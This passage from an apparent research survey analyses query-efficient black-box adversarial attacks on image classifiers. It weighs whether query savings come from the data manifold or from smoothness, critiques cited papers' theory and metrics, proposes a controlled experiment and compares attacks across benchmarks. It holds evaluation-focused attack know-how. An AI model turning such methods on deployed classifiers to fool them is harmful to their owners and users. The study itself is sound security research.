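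## Does the saving come from the data manifold or from smoothness?

Attackers build search spaces from photographs, autoencoders and image generators because they expect these spaces to follow the data manifold. But neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so these spaces also favour changes that vary smoothly from pixel to pixel. QEBA's coarse waves are also smooth, and they worked as well as learned directions even though they were built without any images. Smoothness alone may therefore explain the saving.

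### What each explanation predicts

The manifold explanation is that a search space captures more of the gradient than its dimension alone would predict because the victim model responds strongly to changes that turn one natural image into another. The smoothness explanation is that the model responds more strongly to coarse patterns than to fine ones, whether or not the result looks natural.

Changes that keep an image natural overlap with smooth changes, but the two aren't the same. For example, a row of six pixels with a dark area beside a bright one might have the values (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8). Moving the edge one pixel to the left changes the row by (0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0). The new row is as natural as the old one, but the change is sharp because it affects only one pixel. Adding (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0) is a smooth change, but it may leave a glow that no real scene would produce.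 Brightening the whole row slightly is both natural and smooth.

The manifold and smoothness explanations both predict that smooth changes save queries, so this saving isn't evidence for one over the other. If the manifold explanation is right, a good decoder should also beat a smooth search space with the same number of dimensions, and directions that suit one image should work less well on another. If smoothness is enough, any search space with the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns should do equally well.

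AutoZOOM's enlarged grid did nearly as well as its autoencoder on ImageNet, which suggests that the saving comes from smoothness. However, a poor autoencoder would give the same result even if the manifold mattered.

### Do gradient estimates reveal the manifold?

Garcia and colleagues propose a version of the manifold explanation that also covers attacks without images. They argue that the victim's gradient contains information about the data manifold and that a label-only attacker picks up some of it by estimating the gradient.

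Their argument uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let M be the data manifold, G the victim's gradient and Ĝ the attacker's estimate. If Ĝ depends on M only through G, the data-processing inequality gives

I(M; Ĝ) ≤ I(M; G)

Garcia and colleagues calculate the right-hand side using a data model by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues. Each input has d values and belongs to class +1 or −1. Each value equals the class plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4). The classifier is linear, and its weights are averages over n training samples. In numerical experiments, the mutual information was higher for small d when n was large enough. Garcia and colleagues conclude that reducing the dimension of an attack reveals more information about the manifold.

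The calculation doesn't support this conclusion. They derived the formula for d = 1, and the dimension enters only through the noise σ and, for robust classifiers, the number of training samples. With their constant c = 0.5, σ is 0.5 in one dimension and 2.8 in a thousand. A single value then gives about 0.9 bits of information about the class in one dimension and 0.09 in a thousand, simply because the model has more noise in higher dimensions.

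The formula also uses the wrong probabilities for the gradient. For positive inputs, it pairs a gradient of +1 with the distribution of class +1 and a gradient of −1 with that of class −1, as if the gradient's sign were the input's class. But a linear classifier has the same gradient at every input. The result therefore measures how well the class can be inferred from a value, rather than what can be learned about the data from the gradient.

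Even a correct formula wouldn't describe the attack. In the model, d is the number of values in the victim's data. An attacker who downscales the search to fewer directions changes neither the victim nor its data, so G and I(M; G) stay the same, and so does the inequality's upper limit on what the estimate can reveal.

### Downscaling against an autoencoder

The experiments are more informative than the theory. Garcia and colleagues ran untargeted versions of HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT against a standard network and an adversarially trained one, using 100 CIFAR-10 images with 25,000 queries per image. An attack counted as successful if it changed no colour value by more than 0.031.

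In the downscaled versions, the attacker searches a 16 × 16 grid and enlarges it to 32 × 32 by bilinear interpolation. This grid has a quarter of the dimensions, so it must capture at least half the gradient's length to save queries. Another version of Sign-OPT uses an autoencoder trained on the test images. The attacker decodes a changed code into a picture and blends that picture with the original. Sending the decoded picture directly caused large distortions.

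The table gives results after 4,000 and 14,000 queries. The largest change is averaged over the images, with colour values between 0 and 1.

| Attack | Standard victim: success | Standard victim: FID | Trained victim: success | Trained victim: largest change | Trained victim: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 88%, 100% | 0.06, 0.01 | 15%, 27% | 0.09, 0.06 | 3.57, 1.69 |
| HopSkipJump, downscaled | 82%, 97% | 0.03, 0.01 | 25%, 32% | 0.07, 0.05 | 0.68, 0.37 |
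| Sign-OPT | 52%, 79% | 0.70, 0.00 | 2%, 3% | 0.33, 0.28 | 2.28, 0.59 |
| Sign-OPT, downscaled | 21%, 36% | 0.01, 0.00 | 2%, 3% | 0.37, 0.33 | 0.08, 0.04 |
| Sign-OPT, autoencoder | 20%, 35% | 0.01, 0.00 | 8%, 11% | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.01, 0.21 |

Downscaling clearly helped HopSkipJump against the adversarially trained victim. The downscaled attack succeeded on 25% of images with 4,000 queries, almost as many as the original attack with 8,000 (26%). Against the standard victim, downscaling made both attacks worse.

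Garcia and colleagues state that downscaling improves query efficiency against robust models by up to 28% for HopSkipJump and 76% for Sign-OPT, but they don't explain how they calculated these figures. The CIFAR-10 results show no gain for Sign-OPT. In a separate ImageNet test with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, downscaling raised the success rates after 8,000 queries by factors of 1.4 and 2.1.

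The autoencoder and plain downscaling did equally well against the standard CIFAR-10 model. The autoencoder did better against the adversarially trained one, though it still failed on 89% of images. On ImageNet, downscaling did better, which Garcia and colleagues attribute to the autoencoder's limited training data. These results don't consistently favour either the data manifold or smoothness as the explanation.

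### Is FID a distance to the manifold?

Garcia and colleagues use FID between the attacked images and their originals as a stand-in for distance to the manifold. FID is zero before the attack begins, rises sharply when the attack picks its starting point, and falls as the perturbation shrinks. With the autoencoder, Sign-OPT's FID against the standard victim model peaked at 0.28 and settled near 0.004. Downscaling lowered Sign-OPT's FID by up to two orders of magnitude.

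FID normally uses 2,048 features from the end of the Inception network, too many to compare 100 images reliably. Garcia and colleagues instead used 64 features from an early layer, after only three convolutions, that responds mainly to edges, colours and fine textures. A smooth change hardly affects edges and textures, even if it produces an unnatural image.

For Sign-OPT, after 14,000 queries against the adversarially trained victim, downscaling had reduced FID from 0.59 to 0.04, while the largest colour change had grown from 0.28 to 0.33. An image in which some values have moved by a third of the colour range isn't obviously closer to the manifold. Adding random smooth noise of the same size to the originals and measuring FID again would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't include one.

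### Gradient deviations

They also measured how far each attack's first gradient estimate was from the true gradient, using 50 images and the standard victim. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Attack | Largest difference in any entry | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 4.15 ± 1.13 | 40.7 ± 9.2 |
| Sign-OPT, downscaled | 4.07 ± 1.25 | 40.6 ± 11.0 |
| Sign-OPT, autoencoder | 4.37 ± 1.12 | 49.6 ± 9.2 |
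| HopSkipJump | 4.88 ± 1.21 | 69.3 ± 6.3 |
| HopSkipJump, downscaled | 4.58 ± 1.05 | 55.9 ± 7.0 |

Garcia and colleagues highlight downscaled Sign-OPT as having the lowest deviation, but its Euclidean distance differs from that of ordinary Sign-OPT by only 0.1, about a hundredth of the spread among images. The autoencoder, the only method here that learned from data, increased the deviation. For HopSkipJump, the reduction from 69.3 to 55.9 is too large to be due to chance.

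Even that reduction is hard to interpret, because the distance depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as their directions. An estimate that points exactly along the gradient but is twice as long is as far from the gradient as an estimate of zero. The cosine between the two vectors would have shown directly whether downscaling improved the search direction.

### What the 2023 version changed

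Garcia, Chen and colleagues revised *Less is More* in 2023. They dropped the autoencoder because a label-only attacker may not have the data to train one, so the revision no longer compares learned directions with smooth ones. They also acknowledged that the data-processing inequality gives only an upper limit. Their new graph shows the average mutual information per dimension, and they note that the total still rises with the number of dimensions, but less than proportionally.

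The revision adds an argument based on fitting a linear model to the attack's own queries to find which parts of an image affect the label. The linear model fitted better when the attack used a coarser grid. On CIFAR-10's standard victim, the average R² (the share of variation that the linear model explains) was 0.26 for ordinary HopSkipJump and 0.76 for a 4 × 4 grid. But a 4 × 4 grid has 48 unknowns instead of 3,072, so the same number of queries would give more information about each one even if the grid had nothing to do with the manifold.

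The experiments are better controlled than before. They use 200 images per victim model, include adversarially trained ImageNet models, and measure FID and LPIPS on the first successful image within the bound, which removes most of the difference in perturbation size. The table gives results for HopSkipJump. Efficiency is the area under the curve of success rate against queries, scaled so that RayS, the fastest attack in every test, scores 1.

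| Victim | Search grid | Efficiency | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | Full, 32 × 32 | 0.967 | 0.238 | 0.506 |
| | 16 × 16 | 0.950 | 0.088 | 0.538 |
| | 4 × 4 | 0.485 | 0.016 | 0.642 |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | Full, 32 × 32 | 0.537 | 0.253 | 0.683 |
| | 16 × 16 | 0.720 | 0.074 | 0.623 |
| | 4 × 4 | 0.342 | 0.026 | 0.700 |
| Standard, ImageNet | Full, 224 × 224 | 0.832 | 1.989 | 0.513 |
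| | 64 × 64 | 0.947 | 2.871 | 0.795 |
| | 16 × 16 | 0.890 | 0.411 | 0.765 |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | Full, 224 × 224 | 0.344 | 1.541 | 0.480 |
| | 64 × 64 | 0.655 | 2.567 | 0.777 |
| | 16 × 16 | 0.777 | 0.312 | 0.696 |

If attacks saved queries by staying near the manifold, efficiency should rise as FID and LPIPS fall. On ImageNet, the 64 × 64 grid made the attack more efficient against both victims but also raised FID and LPIPS. On CIFAR-10, the 4 × 4 grid gave a very low FID but made the attack much less efficient. Grids improved all three measures only against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where the 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 grids both did so. The 8 × 8 grid had an efficiency of 0.574, an FID of 0.023 and an LPIPS of 0.646.

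FID and LPIPS also often disagree, although the paper treats both as measures of distance to the manifold. On ImageNet, the 16 × 16 grid lowered FID but raised mean LPIPS from 0.51 to 0.77. Garcia and colleagues dismiss the rise because it is about the size of the standard deviation among images, which is about 0.25. They should have compared it with the standard error of the mean, which is only about 0.02 for around 200 images, so the rise is far too large to be noise.

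They also expected gradient estimates to be more accurate on adversarially trained models, whose gradients look more like recognisable images, but the new measurements on CIFAR-10 don't show this. HopSkipJump's deviation per pixel was 5.42 for the standard model and 5.46 for the adversarially trained one, and downscaling to 4 × 4 reduced both to 3.72. For Sign-OPT, the deviation was higher on the adversarially trained model, and downscaling didn't reduce it on the standard one.

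### How much of the gradient follows the manifold?

A researcher with access to the victim can test the manifold explanation directly by projecting the gradient onto the tangent space, the set of directions along the manifold at a given image. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* to learn when gradients give meaningful explanations of a classifier's decisions. Their measure is the captured share ρ for an attack that searches the tangent space.

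The tangent space of real images is unknown, so the researchers used autoencoders. For MNIST, they trained an autoencoder with ten latent numbers, used its decoder to generate a new dataset of 32 × 32 digits, and trained a classifier on those digits. The decoder's derivatives give the exact tangent space at every generated image. For CIFAR-10, ten latent numbers were too few for realistic pictures, so they passed the photographs through an autoencoder with 144 and used the reconstructions.

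The table compares the measured shares with the share for a random subspace of the same size. The last column gives ρ²·m/n, the factor by which using the tangent space would reduce the queries needed to estimate the gradient, as long as the attacker uses no more probes than the space has dimensions.

| Classifier | Tangent dimensions | Random share | Measured share | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
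| MNIST, standard | 10 of 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 10 times |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 10 of 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 47 times |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 144 of 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1.6 times |

The CIFAR-10 figure comes from the images in a user study. The share was higher than for a random subspace in all six datasets tested, including two of medical images. Adversarial training raised the share in all four datasets where models trained with and without it were compared.

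An attacker who knew the tangent space would therefore save queries, but not many on CIFAR-10. The measurements also don't rule out smoothness as the source of the saving, because the decoders learned from images and their tangent directions are probably smooth. Bordt and colleagues compared the tangent space only with random directions. If the 144 coarsest wave patterns captured as much of the CIFAR-10 gradient as the tangent space does, knowledge of the manifold would add nothing.

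High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier's gradient follows the manifold. Bordt and colleagues constructed a problem in which a classifier makes no errors, yet its gradient is tangent to the manifold at about half the inputs and perpendicular to it at the rest. During ordinary training on MNIST, the share of the gradient tangent to the manifold rose quickly at first, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. A manifold search could therefore help more against one victim model than against another that is equally accurate.

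### Why robust models have more tangential gradients

It isn't obvious why adversarial training should raise the tangent share, since it discourages sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proved in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that a gradient lies mostly in the tangent space exactly when the model is relatively insensitive to small changes off the manifold.

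To see why, add a small random vector u to the image. The model's output changes by about g·u, and the average of its square is proportional to ‖g‖². If u keeps only its part perpendicular to the manifold, the average is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's perpendicular part. The ratio of the two averages is

1 − ρ²

For the MNIST classifiers, this ratio is 0.90 for the standard model and 0.54 for the adversarially trained one. They attribute the difference to training, which combines the pressure towards insensitivity with a loss on real images. The model has to stay sensitive to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but sensitivity in other directions brings no benefit.

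They also distinguish the data manifold from a smaller signal manifold, which contains only changes relevant to the class. If a classifier tells cats from dogs and the background is unrelated to the label, the best classifier ignores the background. An image generator can still change the background in many ways, and an attacker who searches all those changes wastes queries. Even a perfect model of the data may therefore give a larger search space than necessary.

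The higher tangent share is consistent with HopSkipJump's results on CIFAR-10, where downscaling helped against the adversarially trained model but not against the standard one. But adversarial training would also produce this result if it made gradients smoother, so the result doesn't settle the question either.

### Do ordinary attacks leave the manifold?

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold, often in a nearly perpendicular direction. Its theoretical explanation is that if the loss is constant along the manifold near an image, the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold.

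This and the tangent measurements can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A tangent share of 0.31 means that the gradient makes an angle of 72° with the tangent space, so an attack that follows the gradient moves mostly off the manifold. Yet the tangent space, with only ten of the 1,024 dimensions, contains almost 10% of the gradient's squared length, about ten times its proportional share. Searching only within the tangent space can therefore still save queries, but it requires a longer perturbation, about 3.2 times the minimum if the boundary is flat.

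If the loss were exactly constant along the manifold, the tangent share would be zero and searching the tangent space would be useless. An attack that stays on the manifold can succeed only where the victim misclassifies natural images. This fits another result by Stutz and colleagues, who found that robustness to on-manifold attacks was strongly related to accuracy on ordinary test images, while robustness to regular attacks was not. They therefore interpret on-manifold adversarial examples as generalization errors, which should become rarer as a classifier improves.

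Garcia and colleagues describe the images from their downscaled attacks as errors of this kind, but their distance measures don't provide the evidence this requires, that the images lie near the manifold. They concede in *Less is More* that adversarial examples seem to be less common close to the manifold, because the coarsest grids usually had the lowest FID but often had lower success rates.

### Are changes to latent codes smooth?

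A search over an image generator's codes may be another form of smooth search. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) measures the frequencies in the image changes produced by altering a code. Its attack alters an image's code in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, following the gradient of a surrogate classifier. This transfer attack makes no queries, but it shows what kinds of change the decoder produces.

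For 100 images, they subtracted the original from the attacked image and used a Fourier transform to split the difference into waves. They averaged the strength of all waves of the same frequency. This average fell more steeply as frequency rose than it did for any of the pixel-based and diffusion-based attacks in the comparison, so the perturbations were mostly coarse patterns.

Smoothing is another possible cause besides the decoder. Every ten steps, the attack averages neighbouring entries in the change to the code, and Shaar and colleagues don't give a spectrum without this step. Leaving it out increased the average success rate from 89.9% to 98.2% but raised FID from 97 to 128. The higher success rate without smoothing suggests that fine patterns also help fool classifiers.

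The measured difference also includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which accounts for roughly two fifths of the squared change, judging by the average signal-to-noise ratios. Autoencoders tend to lose fine detail, so the part of the change that the attack chose may be even coarser than the spectrum suggests.

Shaar and colleagues interpret the coarse patterns as a sign that the changes follow the image manifold, but a user study with eight people gives little support for this. Participants accepted 91.5% of clean images as original but only 19.0% of those from the latent attack, even though its perturbations were smooth. They accepted 19.2% of images from GI-FGSM, a pixel-based attack, and 57.0% of those from DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model. Changes made with a generative model can therefore look much more natural than those from the latent attack.

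### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A researcher could separate the explanations by running the same label-only attack with four search spaces, each with the same number of perpendicular directions of length 1:

1. the decoder's tangent directions at the image under attack
2. the same decoder's tangent directions at an image of another class
3. the first set of directions with the positions of their waves scrambled
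4. the coarsest wave patterns

For the third set, the researcher splits each direction into waves and shifts every wave by a random amount, using the same shifts for all directions. This preserves the strength of every wave and keeps the directions perpendicular, but it destroys edges and shapes. The scrambled directions are therefore exactly as smooth as the originals, but they don't follow the manifold.

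If the manifold matters, the first set should need the fewest queries. If only smoothness matters, the first and third sets should do equally well. If the second set matches the first but the third does worse, the useful structure is something natural images share, such as edges, and the attacker doesn't need to know where on the manifold a particular image lies. The fourth set would show whether training a decoder is worthwhile.

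The researcher should add each change to the original image, so that reconstruction error doesn't affect the results, and use the same norm bound throughout. With access to the victim's gradients, they can also measure ρ for each set before the attack and check whether it predicts the number of queries. The comparison should cover standard and adversarially trained victims and more than one decoder, because a poor decoder could make smoothness look sufficient even if a better decoder would save more queries than smoothness alone.

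## How do these attacks compare with gradient-free baselines?

A query saving matters only if the attack also beats the best attacks that use no images, whether the saving comes from the manifold or from smoothness. Query counts from separate papers can't establish this, because papers can report different counts for the same attack. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, with a limit of 0.05 on the change to each colour value, Yan and colleagues measured a mean of 887 queries for Bandits, while Bai and colleagues measured 1,165. NP-Attack's mean of 867 is 26% below Bai and colleagues' figure for Bandits but only 2% below Yan and colleagues' figure.

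### What makes two counts comparable?

A fair comparison requires both attacks to target the same victim model. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks in shared code and found that a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, were generally harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Image size matters too, because attacks succeeded less often on smaller versions of the same photographs.

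A fair comparison also requires the victim model to return the same kind of output to each attack. For targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only attack at 20% within 10,000 queries. Success was nearly perfect when the victim returned full scores.

A comparison also has to use the same norm and bound for every attack. In the benchmark, Square Attack succeeded on 31% of images when each colour value could change by up to 1/255, and on all of them at 32/255. Zheng and colleagues also ran most attacks under both norms, including attacks designed for only one.

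Targeted attacks need a separate comparison. The benchmark allows 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one, because most targeted attacks wouldn't produce any adversarial examples with 10,000. The difficulty also depends on the target class. Zheng and colleagues used the class in the middle of the victim model's ranking, which is probably easier to reach than the least likely class.

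The query count also depends on the stopping rule. Score-based attacks usually stop at the first wrong label, while label-only attacks usually stop once the perturbation is small enough. The count for a label-only attack also depends on the starting image, so two label-only attacks should be compared using the same starting images and the same final perturbation size.

Finally, a small test can produce a ranking by chance. If every count lies between 0 and N, the standard deviation across images is at most N/2, so the standard error of a mean over C images is at most

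N / (2√C)

With a budget of 10,000 queries, the standard error of the mean query count can be as large as 158 for 1,000 images and 500 for 100. Bai and colleagues used 100 images, so chance could explain the whole difference between the two results for Bandits. Running both attacks on the same images usually reduces the standard error of the difference between them, because an image far from the decision boundary is hard for every method.

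### How should failures count?

Suppose that two attacks try the same five images with a budget of 1,000 queries. Attack A succeeds after 100, 200, 300, 800 and 900 queries. Attack B takes 150, 250 and 350 queries on the first three images and fails on the other two. A is faster on every image, but averaging only over successes makes B look better:

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
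| Success rate | 100% | 60% |
| Mean over the attack's own successes | 460 | 250 |
| Mean over images that both attacks fooled | 200 | 250 |
| Mean with each failure counted as 1,000 | 460 | 550 |
| Median with failures ranked last | 300 | 350 |
| All queries divided by the number of successes | 460 | 917 |

Zheng and colleagues average over successes. To compare the difficulty of different victims, they divide this mean by the success rate, but that doesn't fully correct the problem. Attack B would score 250/0.6 ≈ 417, still better than A's 460. With q̄ as the mean over successes, s as the success rate and N as the budget, the number of queries spent per success is

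q̄ + N·(1 − s)/s

Dividing q̄ by s gives the same formula with q̄ in place of N. This assumes that a failed attack uses no more queries than an average successful one, although a failed attack normally uses the whole budget.

Looking only at query counts can also make adversarial training seem to hardly help. Attacks on adversarially trained models took about as many queries as attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, but far fewer of them succeeded. By contrast, a defence that adds random noise to each input raised the number of queries but reduced success only slightly.

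Plotting success rate against queries avoids having to assign a value to failed attacks. The benchmark includes such graphs for score-based attacks, but for label-only attacks it plots the size of the remaining perturbation instead.

### Score-based attacks

The table compares attacks that use sample images with baselines tested under the same conditions. The numbers are mean queries.

| Test | Victim and limit | Attack that uses images | Gradient-free baseline |
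|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2020 | Inception v3, untargeted, largest change 0.05 | NP-Attack: 867 | Bandits: 1,165 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2020 | Inception v3, targeted, largest change 0.05 | NP-Attack: 8,001 | 𝒩Attack: 14,229 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | ResNet-50, untargeted, Euclidean length 12.27 | Spanning attack: 330 | Same attack in the full space: 590 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-50, both norms and both goals | NP-Attack and AdvFlow: behind SignHunter | SignHunter: best of the gradient-estimation group |
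| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-50, untargeted, largest change 0.03 | AdvFlow: high success but many queries | Square Attack and SignHunter: fastest in their groups |

The first three rows come from the designers of the attacks that use images, and all three favour those attacks. The independent benchmark shows the opposite. It groups NP-Attack and AdvFlow with NES, Bandits and SignHunter, and SignHunter, which uses no sample images, performs best in that group. Square Attack performs best in the random-search group, which includes SimBA.

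The choice of baseline explains part of the difference, since Bandits and 𝒩Attack are weaker baselines than SignHunter. Another likely reason is the limit on how much each pixel value can change. SignHunter and Square Attack change nearly every value by the full amount allowed, while NP-Attack and AdvFlow clip decoded images to stay within the limit, which can leave many values changed by less.

Poor settings are a less likely explanation, because Zheng and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers where these existed and searched for reasonable ones otherwise. Some doubt remains for norms and victim models that an attack's designers hadn't tested.

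AdvFlow did better when judged by success rate alone. Zheng and colleagues list it with Square Attack and SignHunter among the attacks that performed well across different limits on the largest change. One likely reason is that its decoder can produce every direction, which avoids the larger perturbations that a small subspace requires. But its model of natural images didn't save many queries.

Loose perturbation limits hide differences between attacks. At a limit of 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other score-based attack succeeded on 100%. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend testing on harder problems, such as targeted attacks and adversarially trained models.

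### Label-only attacks

For label-only attacks, the benchmark includes QEBA and two successors that use trained generators. NonLinear-BA decodes random codes into search directions, and PSBA also adjusts the size of the search space during the attack. The benchmark's main pixel-space competitors are RayS and the Sign Flip Attack (SFA). Both look for a perturbation that moves pixel values up or down by equal amounts, and they update it by flipping some of the signs.

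| Test | Conditions | Attack with a restricted or learned search space | Pixel-space baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | ResNet-18, ImageNet, looser threshold, 10,000 queries | QEBA: 74% to 76% success | HopSkipJump: 50% |
| Garcia and colleagues, 2023 | Adversarially trained ImageNet model | HopSkipJump on a 16 × 16 grid: efficiency 0.777 | RayS: 1; HopSkipJump: 0.344 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Defended ImageNet models, targeted, 100,000 queries | QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA: about 40% success | RayS and SFA: over 70% |
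| LGC paper, 2026 | ResNet-50, targeted, 10,000 queries | LGC: perturbation of 12.8 | HopSkipJump: 21.6; CGBA: 50.4 |
| LGC paper, 2026 | ViT, untargeted, 10,000 queries | LGC: perturbation of 3.1 | CGBA: 1.7 |

Restricting the search space clearly helps HopSkipJump, but the restricted versions don't outperform every pixel-space attack. RayS, which searches in pixel space, was faster than all the downscaled attacks in Garcia and colleagues' tests, and much more successful than QEBA and its successors against the defended models in the benchmark.

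However, the benchmark's test of defences limits the largest change to any colour value, which favours RayS and SFA, whereas QEBA was designed to reduce Euclidean length. Suya and colleagues note that attacks that estimate gradients tend to be better at shrinking a perturbation, while gradient-free attacks tend to be better within a fixed limit, especially one on the largest change. The difference between 40% and 70% may therefore not hold under a Euclidean limit.

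RayS also makes an assumption about images. Like SignHunter, it flips large blocks of values first and then smaller ones, so its early perturbations have a coarse structure. Its success shows that an attacker can exploit this structure without training a model, but it doesn't show that structure is unimportant.

The benchmark gives little reason to prefer trained generators to fixed subspaces. In untargeted attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, Zheng and colleagues found that QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA reduced the perturbation at similar rates. All three build on HopSkipJump, so the comparison mostly reflects the quality of their search spaces. This fits the earlier finding that smooth patterns often work about as well as learned directions.

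GeoDA, a geometric attack, also performed worse than RayS. The benchmark doesn't include CGBA, whose results in the LGC paper depend strongly on the victim model.

### How the gap changes with the budget and the goal

Each value in the next table is the smaller of the perturbations left by HopSkipJump and CGBA, divided by LGC's perturbation after the same number of queries. A value above 1 means that LGC's perturbation was smaller. The figures come from the LGC paper's ImageNet results.

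| Victim and goal | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| ViT, untargeted | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| ViT, targeted | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In untargeted attacks, LGC's advantage over the baselines shrinks at large query budgets. In targeted attacks, LGC starts at about the same level as the baselines, and its advantage grows at large budgets.

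Both patterns could arise because limiting the search space also limits how small the perturbation can get. Untargeted attacks get close to this minimum within 10,000 queries, and the pixel-space attacks then catch up. Targeted attacks start from an image of another class and are still far from the minimum after 10,000 queries, so their advantage over pixel-space attacks may also shrink at budgets closer to the 100,000 queries the benchmark allows.

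Targeted attacks can save more or fewer queries than untargeted ones. On ImageNet, the best baseline needed 1.3 times as many queries on average as NP-Attack in the untargeted test and 1.8 times as many in the targeted one. For Subspace Attack on CIFAR-10, the saving was smaller for targeted attacks.

### Surrogate models as a rival source of savings

An attacker can use surrogate classifiers instead of modelling images, and the best score-based and label-only attacks in the benchmark did so. MCG, which combines a trained generator with surrogate models, was the best score-based attack. PRGF, which mixes a surrogate's gradient with random directions, was a close second. CISA, which also uses a surrogate's gradients, was the best label-only attack under both norms and for both goals.

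CG-Attack, another of the strongest score-based methods, shows that a generative model can be useful if it models the perturbations that fool surrogate classifiers on a given image, rather than modeling images as AdvFlow does. Zheng and colleagues found that CG-Attack reached high success rates much faster than AdvFlow.

Surrogates can save so many queries that a baseline without them isn't a fair comparison. ODS-RGF, a score-based attack that takes its search directions from surrogate gradients, seemed to beat Square Attack. Suya and colleagues repeated the test and added a simple competitor, Hybrid-Square, which first attacks the surrogates and sends the resulting images to the victim, then runs Square Attack on those that fail to fool the victim.

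| Attack | Surrogates used | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

Most of Hybrid-Square's saving probably comes from images that worked immediately. If each of these took one query and the others took as many as in plain Square Attack, about 95% of the images must have worked at once:

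1 + 0.05 · 2,317 ≈ 117

Such a saving depends on how similarly the surrogate and the victim respond to attacks. The table shows success rates for transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 from BlackboxBench's online leaderboard, in one setting with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. I-FGSM takes repeated steps along the signs of the surrogate's gradient. The Bayesian attack uses many variants of the surrogate, made by training it further.

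| Victim | I-FGSM | Bayesian attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 37.9% | 98.9% |
| Wide residual network | 29.9% | 98.0% |
| VGG-19 | 14.2% | 87.6% |
| PyramidNet | 4.9% | 64.4% |
| Wide residual network with adversarial training | 4.2% | 5.1% |

Suppose an attacker tries the Bayesian attack's image first and, if it fails, runs a query attack that takes 1,000 queries on average. The expected total is about 21 queries against the ordinary wide residual network and about 950 against the adversarially trained network, which has the same architecture. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where attacks transferred well mainly between models trained in the same way.

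Even so, MCG's success rate was only 10% to 15% lower on the benchmark's defended models than on an undefended ResNet-50. MCG could use up to 100,000 queries per image in this test, so it didn't have to rely on transfer alone.

Using queries to improve the surrogates may help much less. *TransferBench* (2025) tested transfer attacks that combine several surrogates, in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including robust victims. It found that adjusting these attacks with the victim's answers brought little or no benefit over attacks without this adjustment. This result covers only transfer attacks, so it doesn't show that queries are useless in searches such as MCG or Subspace Attack.

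### What the attacker must own

The spanning attack needs about 1,000 unlabelled photographs, and LGC needs an autoencoder, which can be trained on a different dataset. Hybrid-Square and ODS-RGF had four trained classifiers in the test above. For a victim trained on ImageNet, anyone can download classifiers for the same classes, so it is hard to argue that photographs are the attacker's best way to save queries. For a private set of classes, such classifiers may not exist, but photographs are still easy to collect. Surrogates trained on other data can still help, but according to Suya and colleagues, transfer attacks succeed less often when that data doesn't overlap with the victim's training data.

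The test by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to a comparison with equal resources, since each attacker had 1,000 images. Using the images to span a search space worked much better than using them to train surrogates, even though the attacker who trained surrogates also had labels. With more labelled images, the result could reverse. Suya and colleagues point out that an attacker with ample data can also train classifiers, so attacks designed for large datasets should be compared with attacks that use surrogates. They also recommend measuring how each method's performance changes with the amount of data, which would show how much data it takes for one to overtake the other.

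### Comparisons that are still missing

The benchmark covers attacks published from 2017 to 2023. It leaves out AutoZOOM, the spanning attack, Latent-HSJA, CGBA and SurFree, as well as newer label-only attacks such as ADBA and LGC. SurFree is a label-only attack from 2020 that can succeed within 500 queries, according to Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues. Because LGC is missing, readers can't use the benchmark to check LGC's results against CGBA or to find out whether LGC would beat RayS or CISA under the same limits.

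It is also unclear whether a model of images would improve the strongest baselines. Most of the subspace and generator-based label-only attacks modify HopSkipJump. The diffusion attack did use Square Attack and SignHunter on codes, but there was no matching test on pixels. A direct test would run RayS, Square Attack and SignHunter with and without the learned search space, on the same images and with the same norm bound. It would also include an attacker who uses the same data to train surrogates.

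## What does the query count leave out?

An attack without a norm bound can lower its query count by changing what the picture shows. If the attack turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and the victim model labels it "dog", the researcher's program records a success, although the model made no error. The query count also omits the attacker's spending on data and computing, and it usually comes from tests where the model's owner does nothing to stop the attack.

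### Does the image keep its class?

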